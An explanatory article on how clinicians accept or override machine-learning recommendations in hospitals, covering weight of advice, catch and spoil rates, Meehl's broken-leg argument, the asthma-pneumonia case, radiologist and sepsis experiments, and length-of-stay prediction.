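# Clinicians' judgement as a check on machine-learning recommendations

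## What does it mean for a clinician to correct a model?

Hospitals use machine-learning models, computer programs that find statistical patterns in past patients' data, to estimate which illness a patient has, how likely the patient is to deteriorate and how long the patient will stay. In most of these uses, a physician or nurse sees the estimate and makes the decision. Every model makes mistakes, so for safety hospitals rely on clinicians to notice them. Studies of how well they do this use similar names for several different measures.

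Suppose a model predicts that a man admitted to hospital with pneumonia will have a length of stay (the number of days a patient spends in a hospital or unit) of 8 days. His physician has examined him and, before seeing the prediction, expects 4. After seeing it, she settles on 6 and plans his discharge for day 6. The 8 is a recommendation, meaning any output a model offers a clinician, whether a diagnosis, a risk, a number of days or a proposed action. The 6 is an override because her final decision departs from the recommendation, even though she moved two days towards it.

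Psychologists who study how people take advice measure that movement with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

For the physician this is (6 − 4) ÷ (8 − 4) = 0.5. A value of 0 means that she ignored the model, and a value of 1 means that she adopted its number. The formula requires her first estimate, so experimenters ask each participant for a number before showing the advice and for a final number afterwards. On an ordinary ward nobody writes down the first estimate, so anyone who reads the record later finds a prediction of 8 and a plan for 6, and cannot tell how much the prediction changed her mind.

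Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, ran this procedure with 157 general practitioners in the UK. It was a vignette study, in which clinicians decide on written or simulated cases instead of patients in their care. Each doctor estimated the risk of bowel cancer in 20 written cases and then saw the figure from QCancer, an established risk calculator. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, while *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* puts the typical mean in experiments of this design at about 0.3. Few responses were close to the mean, however. Doctors kept their first estimate in 29% of responses and adopted the calculator's figure in 27%, and only 12% of responses had a weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The weight can't be calculated when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, so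 Pálfi and colleagues had to leave 215 of their 3,140 responses out of the calculation.

Weight of advice measures how far a clinician moved toward a recommendation, not whether the move improved her estimate. Suppose the physician first estimated that the pneumonia patient would go home on day 4, the model predicted day 8, and she settled on day 6. If the patient goes home on day 7, the model's wrong recommendation has reduced her error from three days to one. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), an experiment on people's use of advice from language models, counts such a move as good reliance, because on a numerical question a person can switch to a less wrong answer. If the patient goes home on day 4, the same weight of 0.5 has turned an exact estimate into one that is off by two days. To sort length-of-stay predictions into right and wrong, a hospital has to pick a tolerance, such as one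 day either way, and the number of errors depends on that choice.

### How developers train a model, and what an explanation looks like

Developers train a model on past cases whose outcomes they know. They feed in each patient's data, compare the output with what happened, and repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained this way, which estimates the chance that a ward patient will die or move to intensive care within 24 hours. Its training data came from 284,302 adult admissions at the University of Chicago between 2016 and 2022. At successive times after admission, the model takes in 55 items about each patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Developers train image models in much the same way, using photographs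 or scans labelled with a diagnosis.

Either way, the model can use only what its inputs contain. Contextual knowledge is information about the patient or setting that the clinician has and the model lacks, such as the fact that the pneumonia patient's daughter can look after him from Thursday.

Many systems show an explanation beside the recommendation, meaning anything that tells the clinician why the model gave it. For models built on hospital records the usual form is a ranked list of factors, and the usual way to compute the list is with SHAP values. These split a single prediction into a baseline and a contribution from each input. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Predicting Complicated Appendicitis*, which includes a length-of-stay model for children, the formula is

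f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

where f(x) is the prediction for one patient, φ₀ is the baseline, M is the number of inputs and each further φ is the contribution of one input. For the pneumonia patient the baseline might be 5 days. Low oxygen on arrival might add 2 and his age 1.5, and the absence of earlier admissions might take off 0.5, which makes 8.

Some of the factors in such lists make clinical sense. In *Machine learning models for predicting extended length of stay and hospital charges*, a study of patients with bleeding around the brain, a build-up of fluid in the skull pushed the prediction towards a long stay. Others are harder to act on. In *Machine learning models incorporating somatic and mental comorbidities for prolonged length-of-stay prediction*, the number of physical diagnosis codes in the record ranked first in every department's model. Deleting a code would lower that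 number without improving the patient's health. SHAP values describe associations that the model found in its data, so a clinician would be wrong to read them as causes.

Brown and colleagues compared ranked factors with two other forms of explanation. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have altered the output. For example, a patient would have dropped out of the riskiest 5% with a slower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplementary oxygen and a higher blood pressure. A rule-based explanation lists conditions that are enough to produce the output, such as a lactate level above 1.4 at one time and a heart rate above 92 at another. As long as those conditions hold, changes to the other inputs are unlikely to alter the classification. For images, the explanation is often a coloured patch or an outline over the region that most affected the result. Newer systems add a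 few sentences in which a language model argues for the recommendation. Any of these explanations can accompany a wrong recommendation, and it may look no different from one that accompanies a right recommendation.

### Four outcomes

In any one case, the model's recommendation is right or wrong, and the clinician follows or overrides it. Following a right recommendation leads to the right decision, while replacing it with a wrong decision is a harmful override. Replacing a wrong recommendation with the right decision is a corrective override, while following a wrong recommendation leaves the error uncorrected.

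When a model answers a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always corrects it. A diagnosis has more than two possible answers, so a clinician can reject a wrong one and choose another that is also wrong. For example, a model may suggest pneumonia for a patient who has a clot in the lung, and the physician may rightly reject pneumonia but diagnose heart failure instead. This case counts as an uncorrected error because the patient is no better off.

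Two rates summarise how well a group of clinicians corrects a model. The catch rate is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that the clinicians correct. The spoil rate is the share of its right recommendations that they turn into wrong decisions.

Hospital records rarely show directly whether a clinician corrected a model, because the word "override" also covers departures that have nothing to do with whether the model was right. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, sort overrides into five types by their source. The clinician may have information that the system lacks, or may judge the same information differently. Lack of time or staff may get in the way, or a local protocol may take precedence. The fifth source is capability. In their example, a nurse practitioner accepts the evidence for a heart-failure drug but has never started a patient on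 it alone, and refers the patient to cardiology instead. Singh and colleagues work for a company that sells to this market and have yet to validate the scheme, but this case shows a real difficulty with counting overrides, since the referral looks like disagreement with the model even though the nurse practitioner accepts the evidence. Their other example is a clinician who accepts 95% of everything the system proposes, and this apparent agreement carries almost no information.

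### When overrides add up to a gain

Write a for the model's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right, c for the catch rate and s for the spoil rate. The model is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, and clinicians put right c × (1 − a) of the total. It is right in a share a, and clinicians spoil s × a. Accuracy after the clinicians have decided is therefore

a + c × (1 − a) − s × a

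and it exceeds the model's own accuracy only if

c × (1 − a) > s × a.

Clinicians improve on the model's accuracy only if the catch rate times the model's error rate exceeds the spoil rate times its accuracy. When the model is accurate, clinicians have few errors to catch and many right answers to spoil, so a small spoil rate can outweigh a much larger catch rate.

Take 1,000 cases and clinicians who catch 40% of errors and spoil 5% of right recommendations.

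| Outcome | Model 80% accurate | Model 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation, followed | 760 | 855 |
| Right recommendation, spoiled (harmful override) | 40 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendation, put right (corrective override) | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong recommendation, error gets through | 120 | 60 |
| Right decisions in the end | 840 | 895 |

With the 80% model, clinicians correct 80 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce 40, so final accuracy rises to 84%. With the 90% model, the same clinicians correct 40 errors and introduce 45, so final accuracy falls to 89.5%. The break-even model accuracy is a = c ÷ (c + s), where c is the share of the model's errors that clinicians correct and s is the share of its correct answers that they make wrong. For these rates (40% and 5%), it is 88.9%. This calculation assumes that the two rates stay the same as the model improves, which may not be true. It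 also counts all errors equally. A hospital that considers a missed cancer far worse than an unnecessary scan would have to weight the cases before adding them up.

Experiments can supply the four counts directly. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from a language model that the researchers had arranged to be right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, fixing an error in 9.7% of all trials and changing a right answer to a wrong one in 20.8%. They therefore caught 39% of the model's errors but overrode 28% of its right answers, and their accuracy was about 64%, where always following the advice would have given 75%. These were lay people judging cars, so the figures don't measure how physicians perform. They do show that people can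 catch errors at close to the 40% rate in the worked example and still be clearly less accurate than the model alone.

The condition compares the clinician and model working together against the model alone. A hospital may care more about whether they do better than the clinician alone, and the two comparisons can give different results. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, each before and after seeing the model's diagnosis. Their final diagnoses were much better than their first, with 384 errors corrected and 46 right diagnoses changed to wrong ones. They were much less successful at correcting the model. When their first diagnosis differed from the model's, they rejected the model's 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in 33 of those cases. Strangely, the model had agreed with the clinician's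 first diagnosis in 33 of the 46 cases where a right diagnosis became wrong.

### Agreement, trust and accuracy

Studies of clinicians and models often report how frequently the two agree, how much the clinicians trust the model, or how accurate the final decisions are. A reader who confuses these measures will draw the wrong conclusion.

Agreement is the number of final decisions that match the model's, divided by all decisions. It limits how accurate those decisions can be but does not determine their accuracy, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows. If a model is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds, their accuracy can range from 33.3%, when they override only its right answers, to 100%, when they override exactly its wrong ones. This range narrows to the model's own accuracy as agreement approaches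 100%.

Agreement also doesn't show that the model influenced the clinician. If the physician had expected 8 days from the start, she would have agreed with the model without relying on it. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of clinicians reasoning with AI information, distinguishes confirmation, where the clinician already had a plan that the system matched, from acceptance, where the clinician had no plan yet and took the system's. Many participants also said they agreed with the information but that it had not affected their decision. Some researchers therefore count only cases where the person and the system initially disagreed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), for example, defines the switch fraction as the share of these cases in which the person changes to the system's answer. This measure doesn't show whether switching was the right decision.

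Trust is an attitude, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people. In the study by Brown and colleagues, 39 nurses and physicians rated whether an explanation had increased their trust in a model's prediction, and the average was 0.40 on a scale from −2 to +2. All five cases were high-risk patients whom the model had correctly flagged, so the study did not test whether the clinicians could spot a mistaken flag. In one experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the model's prediction made them more accurate, while adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many such experiments, found that expert clinicians thought less of AI or trusted it less than non-experts in four of the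 five studies that compared their attitudes. Yet in nine studies the two groups improved to a similar degree with AI help.

Accuracy is the measure closest to what matters for the patient, but it doesn't show how people reached their answers. Mishra and colleagues gave some participants only the model's overall verdict. Others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with written reasons. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second. The second group rejected fewer right answers but also caught fewer of the model's errors, 35.4% against 43.8%. These participants had followed the advice more often, which raises accuracy when the advice is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 16 reported accuracy and 20 used novices rather than people with relevant expertise.

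### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Researchers use "over-reliance" to mean following wrong advice, which can happen without automation bias. For example, a physician may check a scan carefully, find no sign of an error because the image contains none, and follow the machine's wrong reading. To establish automation bias, a study has to show either that the clinician could have found the error but did not look hard enough, or that she would have decided correctly without the machine.

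The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, an undue distrust of advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses the term when people use recommendations from humans more than those from AI, and "algorithm appreciation" for the reverse. Clinicians do not always show aversion. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) gave 283 palliative-care professionals the same advice on patients' chances of surviving two weeks, telling half that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from another clinician. The mean weight of advice was 0.44 for the supposed algorithm and 0.31 for the supposed colleague, although the first group had read that the algorithm was only as accurate as a doctor or nurse.

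Frequent overriding is weak evidence of aversion. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, and a high rate is reasonable if most of the alerts are useless. Distrust is undue when it ignores how often the model is right. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, a clinician who overrides 30% of its recommendations at random fixes 60 errors in 1,000 cases and creates 240 new ones. A clinician with complete automation bias, who never overrides, leaves all 200 of the model's errors in place and adds none.

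## When does a clinician's knowledge of the patient improve on the model?

A clinician who overrides a good model at random will make worse decisions than the model. To improve on it, she has to know which recommendations to reject. The usual reason to think she knows this is that she has met the patient, while the model has only the record. Psychologists debated this argument for decades before hospitals used machine learning. Their best-known example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, who set out the dispute in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

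### The broken leg

Meehl imagined a formula that uses facts such as a man's age and habits to predict whether he will make his weekly visit to the cinema. This week it puts the chance at, say, 90%. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are so rare that none occurred in the cases used to build the formula, so it has no term for them. The observer doesn't need statistics on broken legs to know that a man in plaster rarely goes out. Her override is corrective because it draws on contextual knowledge that the formula lacks.

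The example is part of an older debate. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to predicting what one person will do from what similar people have done. If 80% of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he argued, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Many clinicians agreed, and believed they understood the individual in front of them in a way that no table of frequencies could capture. Meehl granted that an observer sometimes knows something decisive. He wanted to find out how much this helped by comparing how often clinicians and formulas correctly predicted the same outcomes.

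Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes a preface that Meehl wrote in 1996, after other researchers had pooled 136 studies from many fields that compared clinicians' informal predictions with a mechanical method. No more than 5% of the studies found the informal predictions more accurate, though in many of the others the two were about equally accurate. The clinicians' observations were often good, but the clinicians were less good at combining them into a prediction. In one early comparison, on patients who received shock therapy, the "facts" in the equation were psychiatric raters' own rather vague impressions, yet the equation predicted the results much better than the psychiatric staff did.

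Those studies compared clinicians with formulas, whereas the broken-leg case involves a clinician who sees the formula's answer and decides whether to depart from it. Meehl expected people to find far too many broken legs, and advised them to depart from a formula very seldom. In 1989 he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reviewed the evidence in the journal *Science* and concluded that clinicians who were free to make exceptions made too many, and that their wrong changes outnumbered their right ones. In one example, clinicians diagnosed progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. Without a statistical rule, inexperienced clinicians got 63% of cases right and experienced ones 58%. When they saw the rule's answers, they got 68% and 75% right, but the rule alone got 83% of new cases right. The clinicians departed from the rule even though they worked from the same test results and so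 had no broken leg to find.

An observer who sees too many broken legs can create many more errors than he corrects. Suppose the formula predicts on 1,000 evenings that the man will go to the cinema, and he goes on 900 of them. On 5 evenings his leg is in plaster and he stays at home each time, so an observer who overrides the formula on those evenings corrects 5 errors and creates none. On another 100 evenings the man looks tired, and he stays at home on 20 of these, which is twice his usual rate. Tiredness is therefore real evidence, but an observer who overrides the formula whenever the man looks tired corrects 20 errors and creates 80.

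The condition for a gain, c × (1 − a) > s × a, rearranges to

c ÷ s > a ÷ (1 − a)

The left side, the catch rate divided by the spoil rate, is how many times more often the observer overrides the formula when it is wrong than when it is right. The right side is 9 for a formula that is right 90% of the time. The observer who acts on tiredness overrides 20 of the formula's 100 errors and 80 of its 900 correct predictions, so her ratio is 20% ÷ 8.9%, or 2.25. It would have to be four times as high to reach 9. Overriding because of the plaster cast gives a ratio well above 9, because the man never goes out in it and so the override never spoils a correct prediction.

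### Asthma and pneumonia

Clinicians know facts about individual patients, such as a broken leg, but they also know how hospitals treat whole groups of patients. They once used this broader knowledge to identify an error that no accuracy test would have found.

In the 1990s a group of American researchers compared models for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The neural networks, which nobody could interpret, were clearly more accurate than logistic regression, the traditional statistical method. Another method was less accurate than the networks but produced rules in plain language. According to one of these rules, a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

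Physicians know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but a rule learned from patient records linked asthma to a lower risk of death. Rich Caruana, who had worked on neural networks trained on the same data, explained why with colleagues in 2015. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule was accurate for the records, but using it to send people with asthma home would have endangered them. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see. They judged the networks too risky for real patients and chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but readable.

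Asthma was among the model's inputs, but the physicians knew why patients with asthma had survived, and the data did not contain that reason. Suppose that 10 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall, and that 5 in 100 of those with asthma die when they go to intensive care, while 20 in 100 of them would die at home. A model trained on the records learns that patients with asthma have a 5 in 100 risk of death. That figure is right as a forecast for patients who receive the usual care, but a clinician who sees it on the screen could also use it to decide whom to send home, and for that purpose it is badly wrong.

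This case also shows a problem with judging overrides from hospital records. A physician sees "low risk" beside a patient with asthma, rejects it and sends him to intensive care, where he recovers. Her treatment made the prediction come true, so the record now shows a low-risk patient who survived. The recommendation looks right and her override looks unnecessary. A reviewer who scores the model against outcomes would probably count her decision as harmful.

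### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Neither example shows how much a clinician's knowledge helps in ordinary cases, where most patients have no broken leg. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which first circulated in 2023. In their experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read X-rays remotely for American hospitals.

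The model was CheXpert, an academic image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to estimate the probability that the patient has each finding. The contextual information was the treating doctor's notes when ordering the X-ray, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. To show how this information can matter, Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a cloudy patch on a lung, which may be fluid, pus or blood. It is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they don't.

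The researchers crossed the two kinds of information to make four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the model's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's history, and the X-ray with both. They ran the experiment in three versions, because each version guards against a weakness in the others:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 in every condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
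- In the second, 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients in all four conditions. Their four sessions were at least two weeks apart, so that they would forget what the model had shown them.
- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the model and then read them again with it.

For each finding, a radiologist used a slider to give a probability and then decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital, Mount Sinai, who assessed every patient. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability was above 50%. The panel saw the patient's history as well as the X-ray, which may favour participants who also saw the history. However, the results held when the researchers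 built the standard from other participants' readings instead.

The main results cover two broad findings, an abnormal heart or chest outline and clouding in the lungs.

| Effect on the radiologists | Showing the model's probabilities | Showing the patient's history |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between their probability and the model's | 18.3% smaller | No significant change |
| Gap between their probability and the panel's verdict | No significant change | 4.0% smaller |

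The radiologists moved towards the model but ended up no closer to the panel. The history reduced their average gap from the panel, which was about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, by 4%, or roughly 0.01. Giving them both the history and the model's output had no detectable effect beyond the two separate effects.

The model's failure to help is odd, because it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measure accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a score ranks a patient who has the finding above one who does not. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and the model's was 0.85. Combining the model's probability with the radiologist's own reading in the best possible way gave 0.88. So the radiologists, who had the patient's history for this comparison, did have some information that the model lacked, and using it perfectly would raise the model's AUC by about 0.03.

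The radiologists' gains and losses from using the model cancelled out on average. They did better with the model when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it gave a middling probability. They also did better with it when their own unaided reading was uncertain, and worse when they had been confident that the finding was absent. A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse on average for having more of it, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

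To find out how, the researchers fitted a formula for a radiologist's final belief, written in log odds. (The odds of a 20% chance are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and log odds are the logarithm of that.)

final log odds = b × (evidence from the model) + d × (log odds from her own reading)

Correct reasoning gives full weight to both the model's evidence (b = 1) and the radiologist's own reading (d = 1). The best-fitting formula had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of full weight and their own reading nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the reverse of automation bias.

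Neglect alone can't explain the losses, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up better off than before. The radiologists also treated the model's probability as if it were independent of their own reading, when both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of a finding at 20%. The model's probability, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 4. If the model is responding largely to the shadow that she has already taken into account, the correct multiplier might be only 1.2, which would bring her to 23%. With the weights that the researchers estimated, she arrives at about 30%, which is too high even though she has discounted the model heavily.

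Sometimes a radiologist should even lower her estimate when the model's probability is above average. If 10% of patients have a finding and the model gives one patient a 30% probability, a radiologist who has studied the X-ray and thinks the probability is 60% should probably lower her estimate. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

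Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by this error. In 22.5% of readings, treating the two sources as independent pointed in the wrong direction, and the model moved radiologists 0.042 further from the panel. In 25.1%, it pointed in the right direction without overstating the evidence, and the model moved them 0.095 closer. In the remaining 52.4%, it pointed in the right direction but overstated the evidence, and the model moved them 0.032 further away. Weighted by their shares, the three effects nearly cancel, which matches the flat average. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis, and the weights varied between radiologists. With the model, 48% of radiologists improved, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably identified them.

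*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a general mathematical model of the same difficulty, in which a person with private information receives a recommendation and may combine the two badly. One of the two main forces in the model is the value of the AI's information beyond what the person already knows. When the person and the AI have read the same image, that value can be small even if the AI is very accurate.

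### One reader or the other

Agarwal and colleagues then used the model's probability to choose whether the model alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the model should decide each case. They assumed that the model cost nothing and that a radiologist cost $10 per patient, the approximate rate in the experiment. They estimated from the radiologists' follow-up decisions that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed finding. They did not know the dollar cost of a missed finding, so they tried a wide range of values.

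For clouding in the lungs, the model should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should decide without seeing the model's prediction. This is because radiologists did best without the prediction when the model was uncertain. When the model was confident that nothing was there, seeing its prediction helped them, but the model alone did even better and took none of their time. In the words of the paper, "radiologists should primarily work next to as opposed to with AI."

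This conclusion depends on the radiologists' errors in combining the evidence. The researchers repeated the calculation for a hypothetical radiologist who weighs all the evidence correctly, and once a missed finding cost more than about $100, a growing share of cases went to that radiologist working with the model. Training might therefore change the answer, but the experiment did not test long-term training. It also considered one finding at a time, included only patients with no earlier X-rays and used a model that reads only images. The paper leaves open whether the result holds for generative AI. A system that also used the doctor's notes and laboratory results would already have much of the patient's history, so a radiologist would need to know something else to improve on it.

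### The same weight whether or not you know something

The radiologists with the patient's history stayed as close to the model, on average, as those without it. If they had been using the history to decide when to depart from the model, they might have been expected to depart further. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Tong and colleagues proposed that people instead average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using the same weights in every case, whether or not they have useful private information. They call this naive advice weighting.

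Suppose a model predicts a 6-day stay for each of two pneumonia patients, and their physician always gives its prediction and her own equal weight. She has only a hunch that the first patient will leave on day 4, but she knows that the care home due to receive the second has no bed until day 12.

| Patient | Model | Her own estimate | Her final estimate | Actual stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model lacks | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
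| Care home full until day 12 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 12 |

The physician's estimate is off by one day for the first patient, where she should have followed the model, and by three days for the second, where she should have ignored it. Her weight of advice is 0.5 in both cases, and the ideal weights, 1 for the first patient and 0 for the second, also average 0.5. If a study reported only the mean weight, this physician would get the same figure as one who made no mistakes.

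Tong and colleagues tested the idea online, and neither the task nor the setting was clinical. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's predictions available. They tended to give the algorithm a constant weight, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked. Participants were then better at recognising when they had something to add, and their error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, an intervention discouraged averaging and encouraged participants to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's predictions. Their error fell by 34%.

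It is less clear whether clinicians behave this way. The general practitioners whom Pálfi and colleagues studied seldom settled halfway between their own figure and the model's, so they were not consistently averaging the two. But they had no patient to examine, so the study cannot show whether they kept their own figure when they had good reason to.

### At the bedside in intensive care

An X-ray reading or a predicted length of stay is a single answer, but a treatment recommendation has several parts, and clinicians can accept some and reject others. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians do this for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Two main treatments for the low blood pressure it causes are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Clinicians disagree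 about how much of each to give and when.

The recommendations came from a copy of an existing model, the AI Clinician. It uses patients' measurements to sort them into 750 states. For each state, it picks from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses one that past records associate with survival. Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real past cases, the first without the model and the other three with it. The researchers chose moments where the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

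Seven clinicians ignored the model. They planned treatment from their own assessment, and the model changed none of the 21 decisions they made with it. Three considered the model, which in this study meant accepting the whole recommendation when they were unsure and dismissing it when they were confident. Two relied on it for at least part of every decision. Twelve, the largest group, negotiated. They might accept the vasopressor but reject the fluids, agree with the treatment but change the dose, or agree with the plan but postpone half of it for a couple of hours to see how the patient responded.

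Researchers can't turn these behaviours into catch and spoil rates, because nobody knows the right treatment for these patients. They also can't tell what effect accepting only part of a recommendation has, because the model's survival estimates apply to the whole combination. They can measure agreement instead. Clinicians made the same choice as the model in about 42% of decisions when they saw its recommendation, against 33% when they didn't. Their agreement with the usual choice of the study's senior physicians fell from 63% to 50%. With so few clinicians, these differences could be due to chance.

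The reasons clinicians gave are more informative. Eleven said they would want to examine the patient further. They mentioned raising the patient's legs to see whether the blood pressure responds, which suggests whether more fluid would help, and looking at the heart with an ultrasound probe. One said that if he disagreed with the model, he would walk into the room, do both tests and decide how much fluid to give. Others wanted to see how ill the patient looked. Neither the model nor the clinicians in the study had this information. The clinicians were working from old records, and the researchers had written the case summaries to contain no guidance beyond the data.

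Other reasons had nothing to do with contextual knowledge. Eight clinicians expected the model's recommendations to follow the treatment guidelines and became sceptical when they did not. Five, mostly experienced, compared the recommendations with their own habits. Some complaints were about faults in the design. The model's third-highest fluid level was 75 millilitres over four hours, and one clinician said of such a dose, "that's like sprinkling water on her". Another thought that "population level estimates used to inform individual patient care is fraught", which is close to Allport's argument 80 years earlier. A clinician who rejects a recommendation because it differs from her usual practice may be right, but she isn't acting on a broken leg. Her judgement rests on the same evidence as the recommendation, and clinicians have a poor record against models in such cases.

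### What makes the override corrective

Contextual knowledge can correct a model only if it is neither included in the model's inputs nor implied by them. The care home's lack of free beds meets this condition if the model has only clinical data. A patient's ill appearance may not. A physician who thinks he looks worse than the model suggests may be seeing the effects of low blood pressure and high lactate, which the model has already taken into account. If so, and she adds two days to his predicted stay because of how he looks, she counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the shadow on the X-ray. It helps if she knows the model's inputs, as the participants in Tong's second experiment did.

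The fact also has to be strong enough to justify overriding the model she is using. By the inequality above, if the model is right 80% of the time, the share of its errors that she corrects must be more than 4 times the share of its right answers that she spoils. If the model is right 95% of the time, it must be more than 19 times. A moderately good reason, such as a feeling that the patient is improving quickly, might justify overriding one model but not its more accurate successor. A decisive reason would justify overriding both, because a more accurate model that still has no information about care-home beds will be wrong about that patient too. But decisive reasons are rare. In the cinema example, knowing about the plaster cast could improve the predictions for only 5 evenings in 1,000.

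Once she has a good reason, she should use it to adjust the model's estimate instead of starting again with her own. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* compares asking a person for a complete forecast with asking only how far to move the algorithm's forecast to allow for information the algorithm lacks. For the second pneumonia patient, the first question is "How long will he stay?" and the second is "How many days does the wait for a care-home bed add?" In theory, the second question gives more accurate predictions because people are inconsistent. They make slightly different errors each time they weigh up the age, the oxygen level and the rest, and the second question doesn't require them to do so. The advantage disappears if the forecaster is perfectly consistent, and it shrinks as people become more erratic in judging the information the algorithm lacks. Experiments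 with students and online workers supported these predictions, but none tested clinicians making clinical forecasts.

Often the clinician doesn't yet have the fact and has to go and get it. The intensive-care clinicians' account of their own practice is most encouraging on this point. Disagreeing with a recommendation can lead a physician to go to the bedside and do a leg raise, which may show that she was right or that the model was. Her decision then rests on information the model lacks, whereas overriding the model without the test would have relied on a second opinion about the same numbers. The study could not observe clinicians at the bedside, so it is unknown how often they would go and how often going would change their decision.

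The asthma rule is different because the knowledge that exposed it applied to every patient with asthma. A physician can override the model for each of them, but some busy or new colleagues will miss one. A single conversation with the developers could remove the error for all of them. If physicians only override the model, they will keep sending these patients to intensive care, the patients will keep surviving, and the next model trained on the hospital's records will again predict a lower risk for patients with asthma.

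## Do explanations help clinicians correct length-of-stay predictions?

There is very little evidence on this question. Researchers have compared physicians' forecasts of length of stay with a program's, and have tested whether a recommendation changes the day medical students discharge simulated patients. One hospital network has put a model with explanations into daily use. But of the closest studies, only one assigned explanations at random, and it asked clinicians to predict the length of operations rather than hospital stays. Length of stay is also hard to score because the clinician who reads the prediction later decides when to discharge the patient.

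### What hospitals want the number for

Santos, Resende and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting intensive care unit length of stay*, write that an intensive care unit forecasts its patients' stays to plan beds and staff, to identify patients who have stayed longer than expected and find out why, and to compare its average stay with that of other units. Joint Commission International requires the hospitals it accredits to predict length of stay. Much of the cost comes from the 4% to 11% of intensive-care patients with prolonged stays, who can account for as many as 52% of the days. Insurers also predict days of care when they decide how much of a stay to pay for.

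These uses need different predictions, because a bed manager wants to know when the bed will be free, including any days the patient spends waiting, while a physician planning a discharge wants to know when the patient can safely leave. Suppose a man with pneumonia is well enough to leave on day 4 but stays until day 8 because nobody has arranged the nursing visits he needs at home. A prediction of 8 days is correct for the bed manager, but a physician who read it as advice would keep him four days longer than he needed.

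### When is a length-of-stay prediction wrong?

The length of a stay depends partly on what the physician does after she sees the prediction, whereas a radiologist's report doesn't change whether a shadow on an X-ray is pneumonia. If the model predicts 8 days and the physician plans the discharge for day 8, the prediction will score as accurate, even if it kept the patient in hospital two days longer than he needed. If she takes the prediction as a warning and books home nursing on day 2, he may leave on day 5, and the prediction will score as wrong by three days even though it helped him.

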